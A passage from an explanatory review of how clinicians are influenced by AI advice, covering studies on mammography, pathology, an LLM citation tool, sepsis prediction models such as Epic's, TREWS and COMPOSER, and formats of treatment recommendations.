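According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with radiologists reading without AI. The drops are therefore ambiguous in the same way as the 14-point difference in Pakistan, although the lack of correct AI help cannot alone explain a fall to 19.8% unless the images were very hard. A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer, since categories 1 and 2, for example, both lead to routine screening.

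An eye-tracking study suggests that some readers miss the AI's errors because they look less carefully at the image. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that they made more errors of omission when the AI failed to mark a cancer, with median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) falling from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and its cases included an unusual number of AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

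Mammograms are hard to interpret, and a radiologist who can't decide between two categories has some reason to defer to a system that has just been right ten times in a row. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) used a much easier task. They asked 169 psychology students to sort pictures of tissue by whether most of the cells were dark or light. Half of the students saw a label from a fictitious AI above each picture. The label was wrong on all ten pictures with a particular 40/60 split, which most people could sort correctly by eye.

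On those ten pictures, students averaged 2.21 errors with the labels and 0.69 without them. So a wrong label can mislead someone even when the evidence against it is visible and takes no medical knowledge to understand. Still, the students rejected the wrong labels most of the time. Errors varied widely between students (standard deviation 3.17), which suggests that some followed the wrong labels often and many hardly ever did. In a second experiment, with 199 participants, those who had worked with the labels kept making the same errors after the labels were gone.

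These results limit what a hospital can expect from keeping the raw case on the screen. A visible image lets the clinician catch the software's mistake only if she looks at it as closely as she would have without the suggestion, and then trusts her own reading over the software's.

### Separating automation bias from anchoring

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured automation bias and anchoring separately, using a working AI system that made its own mistakes. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimates displayed. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

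The percentage matters because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample below that threshold, the test can miss a mutation. Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias when an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the expert then switched to the wrong side. This happened in about 7% of all estimates made with AI. Because that total includes estimates where the AI was right, the figure can't be compared with the percentages in the mammography table.

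They treated anchoring as a matter of degree, using a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × expert's own estimate + w × AI's estimate

Here w is the weight the expert gives to the AI's estimate. Suppose an expert estimates 20% alone, the AI estimates 40%, and w is 0.5. The expert's final estimate is 30%, which crosses the 25% threshold. If the true figure is below 25%, this counts as automation bias. If the expert instead estimates 50% and the AI 70%, the final estimate is 60%. The AI has again moved the expert's estimate by 10 percentage points, but this doesn't count as automation bias because the estimate was above 25% both before and after. A study that records only changed decisions would miss this influence.

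The AI's estimates influenced the final answers nearly as much as the experts' own estimates did. Under time pressure, the experts gave the AI more weight. Automation bias did not become more frequent, but when it occurred, the estimates were further from the truth. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI.

It is debatable whether giving the AI a weight near one half is a bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that 50% is generally a rational weight for well-intentioned, independent advice, and the experts' overall performance improved with AI. But it is a problem when an expert gives a poor estimate the same weight as a good one. The experts also never repeated the task without AI, so some of them might have crossed the 25% line the second time even without it.

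### Do planted errors exaggerate the problem?

The objections to these experiments are serious. In the mammography study, Dratsch and colleagues simulated the AI system, and the readings had no consequences for patients. They made 30% of the test suggestions wrong, and researchers in the Pakistan trials made half the suggestions wrong for the physicians who received flawed advice. Sánchez notes that the 30% error rate in the mammography study is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and concludes that the study shows radiologists can be misled, but not how often this would happen in routine screening.

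A higher error rate causes more harm overall. Its effect on each decision is less clear, because a doctor who notices several mistakes in an hour will probably become suspicious of the software. If the software is nearly always right, she has less reason to check it and might be more likely to accept a rare mistake.

The lack of a patient could also skew the results in either direction. With a real patient, doctors have more reason to be careful, but they also have less time and more interruptions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* studied real consultations. An analysis could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had help from the chatbot from those of physicians who didn't, whether in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot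 was wrong.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) planted no errors. They built CORA, an LLM system that searches medical texts and shows the passages behind its answer. Each of 46 physicians who work in dermatology first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and citations, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could then change their own answers.

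The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right. When CORA was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, so real errors misled them in about a third of these decisions, even though each physician had already committed to an answer.

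#### Citations and explanations

In 48 decisions, the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A cited passage can discuss the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct, and Chanda and colleagues argue that such passages make a wrong answer look verified.

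The numbers are small, and good and bad citations were not assigned at random, so a physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's answer. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that showing sources will be enough to make doctors check.

Explaining the AI's recommendations has also had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. An explanation gives clinicians something to check, but they may assume that because it is there, checking is unnecessary.

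### When the benefit outweighs the harm

The same software can help some doctors and harm others, depending on how they respond to it. The change in accuracy is roughly:

change = (share of cases where the doctor is wrong and the AI right × how often she switches) − (share where she is right and the AI wrong × how often she gives way)

Suppose a doctor working alone would be right in 700 of 1,000 cases, and an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, equally often whether she is right or wrong. The AI then has the right answer in 270 of the 300 cases she would get wrong. If she switches to its answer in 64% of those, as in the study of CORA, she gains about 173 correct diagnoses. The AI is also wrong in 70 of the cases she would get right. If she switches to its answer in 35% of those, she loses about 25 correct diagnoses, which leaves a net gain of about 148.

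The next table repeats the calculation with other error rates and other doctors. The persuadable doctor follows correct advice 77% of the time and wrong advice 65% of the time, as physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did when they thought a citation supported CORA. The sceptical doctor follows correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 8% of the time, as physicians in the study did when they thought no citation supported it.

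| AI's error rate | Persuadable doctor (77% / 65%) | Average doctor (64% / 35%) | Sceptical doctor (34% / 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +162 | +148 | +86 |
| 30% | +25 | +61 | +55 |
| 50% | −112 | −27 | +23 |

*Net change in correct diagnoses per 1,000 cases*

When the AI is wrong in one case out of ten, the persuadable doctor benefits most and the sceptical doctor misses many chances to correct her own mistakes. When it is wrong in 30% of cases, the rate in the mammography experiment, the persuadable doctor does worst. At 50%, only the sceptical doctor still benefits. An experiment with many planted errors will therefore make trust look like a bad policy even where it would help in ordinary use. But a hospital can't assume that a 10% error rate applies to all its patients, because software that is right 90% of the time overall may be wrong far more often on unusual ones.

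The calculation slightly overestimates the gain. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of the decisions, and with its actual figures the calculation predicts a gain of 13.3 percentage points, but the physicians gained 11.8. One reason is that the physicians and CORA tended to get the same questions wrong, so CORA had fewer mistakes to correct. The table also holds each doctor's behaviour fixed, although doctors may come to trust the software more or less as they see how often it fails.

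It also counts every diagnosis equally, which no hospital should do. An AI that is wrong 10% of the time corrects about seven of the average doctor's errors for each one it introduces. If the new errors were, on average, more than seven times as harmful as the ones it corrected, patients would be worse off despite the higher accuracy. Treating Mrs Hall's clot as pneumonia could do far more than seven times the harm of mislabelling a mild rash.

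## A sepsis risk score: the patient as one number

A risk score gives a doctor a number for one disease, whereas a ranked list names diseases she can check against the patient. The score usually triggers an alert when it is high enough. A widely used example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, a US electronic health records company. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that Epic released the first version in 2018 and that hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

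### From the record to an alert

The inputs to the first version included demographic details, radiology, laboratory results and medication, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Epic combined them by penalised logistic regression. This method gives each finding a weight, adds up the weights for the findings a patient has, and converts the total into a probability. (The penalty keeps the weights small, so that the model doesn't learn quirks of the patients in its training data.)

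total = starting value + (weight 1 × finding 1) + (weight 2 × finding 2) + …

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total)), where e is about 2.718

Epic's formula is proprietary, so the weights below are invented. Suppose Mrs Hall's hospital replaces the simple score on her screen with this model. The hospital also applies it to Mr Ortiz, who is 58 and newly confused. He has a raised level of lactate, which can build up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen.

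| Finding | Weight | Mrs Hall | Mr Ortiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| Aged 65 or over | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Heart rate over 100 | +0.7 | +0.7 | 0 |
| Temperature over 38.0 °C | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation under 94% | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Antibiotic in the medication record | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0 |
| New confusion | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Raised lactate | +1.6 | 0 | +1.6 |
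| **Total** | | **−2.0** | **−2.0** |
| **Score (probability × 100)** | | **12** | **12** |

Mr Ortiz may have sepsis that is already damaging his organs, while Mrs Hall may have a blood clot and no sepsis. A doctor who sees only the risk score cannot tell the two cases apart.

Some information about Mrs Hall is lost before the model adds up her score. Her temperature of 37.9 °C counts the same as a normal one. Nobody has tested her lactate, and this model treats a missing test as a normal result. It also has no input for her swollen calf.

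Reducing the score to an alert discards more information. If the hospital sets the threshold at 10, both patients trigger an alert. Had Mrs Hall been 64 instead of 67, she would have scored 8 and triggered no alert, with the same illness. A patient with all seven findings would score 77 but would look the same as Mrs Hall if the screen shows only the alert.

Hospitals choose their own thresholds. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, a committee chose a threshold of 6 out of 100 for the first Epic model, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

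### What an alert meant for one patient

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested that first version on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model's AUROC was 0.63. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

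Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. Wong and colleagues report that the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Scaled down to 1,000 stays, the results look like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and gave no alert for 83% of patients without it (its specificity). The chance of sepsis was 22 in 181, or about 12%, for a patient with an alert and about 5% for a patient without one, compared with just under 7% across all patients.

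An alert was weak evidence of sepsis. By Bayes' theorem, it multiplied the odds of sepsis by 33 ÷ 17, or a little under two, while the swollen calf in the earlier example, with its invented figures, multiplied the odds of a clot by four. The absence of an alert was even weaker evidence against sepsis.

Many of the correct alerts were also for patients whose doctors had already acted. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one in 38 of all patients with an alert.

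Epic had reported better performance. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

### When the score repeats the doctor's suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis may start antibiotics and order a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood. Once those orders are in the record, a model trained on past records can raise the patient's score because of them, and the doctor may read the higher score as independent support for her suspicion.

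In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the first Epic model's accuracy came from scores produced after clinicians had begun to act. In 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, they looked for the earliest order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

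| Scores included in the test | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the clinicians' first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Using only scores from before any order, the model did no better than chance. When the researchers removed data by one type of order at a time, blood cultures made the biggest difference (AUROC 0.53) and fluids hardly any (0.61). That fits the suspicion hypothesis, because doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, and Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a statement quoted by Becker's Hospital Review that some of the model's data probably encodes clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

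Another explanation is that sepsis is harder to predict early. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when clinicians first acted, and 79 by the time the patients met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. More than half of the Epic model's drop might therefore have occurred even if the model had not picked up clinicians' suspicion from their orders. The rest of the drop is still a problem, and a score near chance is of little use to a hospital that wants early warning, whatever the cause.

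Mrs Hall's case shows how a risk score can mislead when it includes another doctor's suspicion. Her family doctor prescribed antibiotics on a guess that she had an infection, and that prescription adds 0.9 to her score. Without it she would score 5 and trigger no alert. A senior doctor who reads about the antibiotics and then sees the alert is counting the family doctor's guess twice. The model also counts the antibiotics only as evidence for infection, even though they hadn't worked. A similar problem arises when an AI reads the doctor's list before producing its own.

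In response, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published findings of positive effects on patients.

### The current version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of many small flowcharts of questions about the patient. Each flowchart corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones, and the software adds up their results. Hospitals can tune the model to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues write that the new design addressed earlier concerns about method, including the use of antibiotics as an input. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used this version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

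Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, describe the sepsis model as using 66 inputs to produce a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. They note that the score is not an absolute probability, so a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis.

Wong and colleagues' 2026 study covered 227,091 visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model. For each system, they found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

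| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold | AUROC | Alerted patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. But a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan and at no other site, so a doctor who changes hospitals has to relearn what the number means. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its alerts were correct less often than those at Oregon or Emory because sepsis was rarer among its patients.

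The last column counts each patient once, but clinicians see repeated scores for the same patient, and many alerts come too early or are never followed by sepsis. Wong and colleagues also checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours of an alert. By that measure, staff would have had to evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case.

At Tufts Medicine in Boston, Tuttle and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran the untuned version silently during 31,951 stays. At a threshold of 25, 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but only about 4% of the individual predictions above the threshold were correct. About a third of the patients over 69 who never developed sepsis had a score above the threshold, compared with fewer than 1% of those under 34. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to spare staff repeated alerts, reduced the AUROC for individual predictions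 from 0.62 to 0.53. The researchers think that early false alarms muted later, correct alerts. Tuning might have improved all these results.

The second version also seems to depend much less on clinicians' actions. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC range fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. At Michigan, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.80. The two Michigan studies defined sepsis differently and covered different years, but the contrast with the first version is large.

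Clinicians' suspicion also affects the test through the definition of sepsis. In the 2026 study, a patient had sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs were failing, so untreated sepsis didn't count. An alert could also prompt the orders that later made it look correct, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested another locally trained model on 198,494 visits and found that its performance varied substantially with the definition used (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

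The alerts also seem to come later than clinicians would start treatment. Correct alerts at Emory came a median of 1.9 hours before patients met the criteria for sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes from eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before that point. Clinicians may be quicker to suspect sepsis in a vignette about it than on a busy ward, so their real lead over the alerts is probably smaller. The second Epic model's scores are also unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria during that period.

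### Better results with TREWS and COMPOSER

Some hospitals have reported fewer deaths with other sepsis systems. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied COMPOSER at two emergency departments in San Diego, where the alert went to nurses. They compared 6,217 patients with sepsis from before and after its introduction. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* reports that COMPOSER's introduction was associated with a 17% relative fall in deaths from sepsis. A before-and-after study can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes, such as in staffing or training.

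COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate" when the data are missing, erroneous or unlike those it learned from, as Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (2021). If Mrs Hall's missing lactate test were enough to trigger that label, the doctor would know to order the test instead of trusting a score of 12.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) has been linked more strongly to patient outcomes, though again without randomisation. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, summarises results for 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. When clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). But clinicians may respond fastest when sepsis is obvious or the ward is well staffed,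 and either could affect survival.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how TREWS worked at a 285-bed community hospital in the US. The developers made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, because clinicians wanted something they could verify. This lost some early warning but made doctors more likely to believe the alerts. In a larger evaluation at five hospitals, the system caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The 38% isn't directly comparable with the 12% for the first Epic model, because the clinicians who confirmed the diagnosis had already seen the alert.

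#### What the TREWS page let clinicians see

An alert led to a page that listed the measurements the model used and their values. A star marked the most important ones. To choose them, the software replaced each value with the population average and calculated how much the patient's risk changed. The clinician could then confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrived. The same page had a section for managing treatment.

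In Mrs Hall's case, a star would probably appear beside the antibiotics, since they have the largest weight among her findings. A doctor who knew that the antibiotics had failed could then discount the alert, which is an advantage over a bare number. The list would still omit the calf, and a doctor who read only the starred items would have no reason to check it.

Clinicians may not use such a list much. Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses who had worked with TREWS for at least six months. Competing demands left them little time to explore features such as the stars. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought that it only checked whether measurements crossed fixed limits. They relied on seeing the patient to check an alert, and one emergency physician said that the system "can't help you with what it can't see." They trusted the system because of their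 own experience with it, colleagues' recommendations and validation studies, and didn't expect an explanation of the model's logic in a particular case to change their decisions.

Physicians also said that an alert could make them consider another diagnosis without swaying them. Interviews are weak evidence for this, because people are often unaware of what influenced them. To find out whether the stars help, researchers would need to show some clinicians the alert alone and others the alert with its list, and include cases where the score is wrong. The traffic-light trial and Jabbour and colleagues' study of visual explanations don't answer this, because neither tested a sepsis score.

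## One treatment recommendation, several options, or options to avoid

A sepsis alert leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor. To keep the patient's blood pressure high enough to supply the organs, she can use intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the blood vessels) or both. Later she may need diuretics to remove excess fluid. Guidelines can't determine the right treatment for every patient, according to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), because too much fluid can collect in the lungs, vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, and it is unclear whether to start vasopressors early or try fluids first.

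Software can present advice on a treatment decision as a single recommendation, a choice of several options or a warning about options to avoid. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on critical care physicians. The physicians did best with a single recommendation, although earlier research had suggested that less directive advice would protect them from the software's mistakes by making them think for themselves.

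### How the software ranks twelve plans

The software suggests one of twelve plans for the next four hours. Each plan combines one of four fluid choices (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics) with one of three vasopressor choices (none, one or several).

The software ranks the plans by comparing outcomes among similar patients. To build it, Sivaraman and colleagues corrupted the records of 21,065 intensive care patients with probable sepsis and trained a neural network to restore the original values. The trained network turns each patient's record into a list of numbers, and the software treats patients with similar lists as similar. For a new patient, it finds the 100 most similar cases at a comparable level of illness, groups them by the plan they received, and calculates what share of each group died in hospital. It recommends the plan with the lowest share of deaths.

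With invented figures, the result for one patient might look like this:

| Plan | Similar patients who received it | Deaths | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 litre, no vasopressor | 45 | 9 | 20% |
| Up to 1 litre, one vasopressor | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| More than 1 litre, one vasopressor | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| No fluid, no vasopressor | 12 | 1 | 8% |

The software would recommend giving neither fluid nor a vasopressor. But doctors may have withheld both from those 12 patients because they were already recovering, in which case the low death rate is weak evidence of what would help a sicker patient. Matching patients by severity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The estimate is also unstable, since one more death among the 12 would double it.

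Sivaraman and colleagues first tested the ranking on the records of 6,928 other patients. They couldn't know how those patients would have fared under different plans, so they gave more weight to cases where the doctors had happened to choose what the software would have recommended. The software's plans scored 2.97 points better than the doctors' own (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61) on a measure based mainly on survival.

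Among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, the complicated cases where doctors would most value help, the software's plans scored 2.98 points worse than the doctors'. The interval (−6.24 to 1.38) includes zero, but the drop from the software's advantage in other patients was statistically significant.

### What the physicians chose

For the experiment, the researchers wrote vignettes about six complex cases from the same database. In one, a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection has a blood pressure of 71/53 after a litre of fluid. She may need more fluid, but she is slightly breathless and has faint crackles in her lungs, so she may tolerate it badly.

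Physicians had 14 to 16 plans to choose from for each patient. These were the software's twelve and a few conditional plans, such as giving less than a litre of fluid and starting a vasopressor if that didn't work. Five sepsis experts, who did not see the software's advice, had scored every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). Their scores differed by more than three points for 28 of the 88 plans, so they discussed each of those and agreed on a score. The researchers used the median score for the rest. A physician's choice counted as optimal if it had the highest score for that patient. Up to four plans could share the highest score, which was sometimes only 5.

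The 228 physicians worked in the US, mostly at academic hospitals, and 92% had at least five years of experience in intensive care. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one kind of advice: the plan with the lowest estimated risk, two or three low-risk options to consider, or one to three high-risk options to avoid. Each physician judged four to six cases and received no advice on one of them, chosen at random.

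| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice | Odds ratio compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58) | 0.077 |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.63) | 0.98 |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54 to 1.22) | 0.74 |
| No AI | 47.1% | | | |

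None of the three formats differed significantly from no AI. The confidence interval for the single recommendation excludes 1, which would normally mean a significant difference, but the p-value is adjusted for multiple comparisons and the interval apparently is not. Among the formats, only the single recommendation and the options to avoid differed significantly from each other (odds ratio 2.08, p = 0.002).

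Even that difference depends somewhat on the analysis. Sivaraman and colleagues had registered a plan to compare the full seven-point scores, but switched to the share of optimal choices because it was easier to interpret. In the planned analysis, recommending one treatment still did better than listing options to avoid, but only just (p = 0.049), and its odds ratio compared with no AI fell to 1.22.

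The 31.8% is a simulated score for a physician who always followed the software. That physician would have chosen the optimal plan only where the software's plan had the experts' top score, which works out at about two of the six cases. Sivaraman and colleagues emphasise that physicians far exceeded this figure. But physicians without any advice also exceeded it, at 47.1%, so those who seem to have overcome poor advice may often have done what they would have done anyway. The software's possible benefit is the nine points between 47.1% and 56.3%.

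### Moving to a neighbouring plan

To explain those nine points, the researchers arranged the plans on a grid, with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other. They called a plan adjacent if it was one step from the software's recommendation. For example, if the software recommends no fluid and one vasopressor, either giving up to a litre of fluid or leaving out the vasopressor makes an adjacent plan.

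Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose that exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. The increase was about the same for poor recommendations as for good ones, so physicians did rely on some bad advice. Good recommendations lowered the share choosing a plan adjacent to the recommended one from 48.7% to 21.3%, as physicians moved to the recommended plan itself, while poor recommendations raised that share from 25.5% to 38.8%. For the woman with the kidney infection, physicians who saw the recommendation chose a conditional vasopressor plan 24 percentage points more often, although the software could not have suggested it because none of its twelve plans were conditional.

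This is a plausible account of how poor advice could lead to a good decision, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main result. The researchers added the analysis after collecting the data, and the rise from 25.5% to 38.8% was not significant by itself (p = 0.09). The benefit also depends on how wrong the software is. In the cases with poor recommendations, plans adjacent to the recommended one were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away, so a physician who moved partway towards the advice often chose the optimal plan. If software recommended a stronger antibiotic for Mrs Hall, a doctor who adapted that advice might choose a different antibiotic or a lower dose, but neither change would bring the doctor closer to ordering a scan for a clot.

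Physicians had adapted advice in this way before. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while using an earlier sepsis system, and half of them accepted parts of its recommendations and rejected others. One decided to follow a recommendation to start vasopressors, then rechecked the record, saw that the patient had received no fluids, and added some.

Some comments in the 2026 experiment also suggest that a recommendation physicians disagreed with made them look at the case again. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." But only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments said the advice made them think harder about the patient, and five of those seven had seen a single recommendation.

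### A flag instead of an instruction

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, reached a different conclusion about directive advice. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to send the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

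One group had no AI. The other four received advice from a version of GPT-2, an early language model. For two of these groups, the researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train the model to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either prescriptive, telling participants that the model thought they should call for police help, or descriptive, telling them that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence. When the model suggested medical help, the descriptive version showed no flag.

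The table gives odds ratios for the clinicians. The first two columns of figures compare how often they called the police for different men, and the last shows how much the AI's advice to call the police raised the odds that they did.

| What clinicians saw | African-American compared with white men | Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned | Effect of advice to call the police |
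|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 | 0.85 | |
| Biased instruction | 1.54* | 1.49* | 2.82* |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74* |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57* |

*\* statistically significant*

If clinicians sent the police to 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean sending them to about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. Clinicians who saw no AI and those who saw the biased model's flags showed no such disparity. Non-experts showed the same pattern.

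Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't prove that the groups differ. A rough comparison of their published intervals suggests that chance could explain the gap between 1.54 and 1.12 for race. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap for religion, and much less likely for the gap between 2.82 and 0.87 in how closely clinicians followed the advice.

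The flag seems to have protected clinicians by having little influence on them, which has a cost when the advice is good. If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, an unbiased instruction to do so would raise this to about 54% and an unbiased flag to about 40%. (Unbiased here means that the model treated the groups alike, since the researchers did not measure whether its advice was correct.)

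### Why the two experiments disagree

The conflict is partly a matter of labels. Adam and colleagues compared an instruction with a statement about the patient. In Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis study, all three formats named treatments, and none only described the patient, for example by flagging a high risk of fluid in the lungs. Their results therefore give a reason to doubt lists of options, but not descriptions of the patient.

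Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, came closer to comparing descriptions with recommendations in medicine. They gave 35 trauma clinicians 12 timed vignettes about injured children and asked whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some vignettes a simulated AI system summarised the findings, and in others it also made recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong. The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no AI (confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70), and 1.26 times as high with the summary alone (0.79 to 1.98). The two AI formats did not differ significantly.

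Part of that advantage may not have come from the recommendations, which appeared only at the end of each vignette. When clinicians chose their final answer before the end, they were correct 64% of the time in vignettes that later showed recommendations and 55% of the time in those with only a summary, even though the displays had been the same up to that point.

The number of choices may also matter. In the hotline experiment, clinicians could only send the police or not, so one who half agreed with the AI could not choose a plan in between. But the trauma decisions were also yes-or-no choices, and wrong recommendations rarely changed an answer. In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared while the clinician was still working on the vignette, and only two answers switched from right to wrong. Most clinicians had already answered by then, so the late timing may have protected them.

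The errors also differed in how easily someone could spot them in a single case. A specialist can check a recommendation for more fluid against the crackles in a patient's lungs. But someone reading a single hotline summary can't tell that the model would have advised differently about a white man. Each decision to send the police might look defensible, and the bias would appear only when someone compared many calls.

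Expertise probably explains less. Clinicians were about as susceptible as non-experts to the biased instructions, but most of them are not trained to decide whether to call the police. The sepsis physicians specialised in the decision they faced, yet they moved towards poor recommendations as readily as good ones. Their knowledge may have helped them more in finding a better plan close to the one recommended than in recognising bad advice. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also found that the effect of expertise varied between studies and that clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

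#### The cost of reading several options

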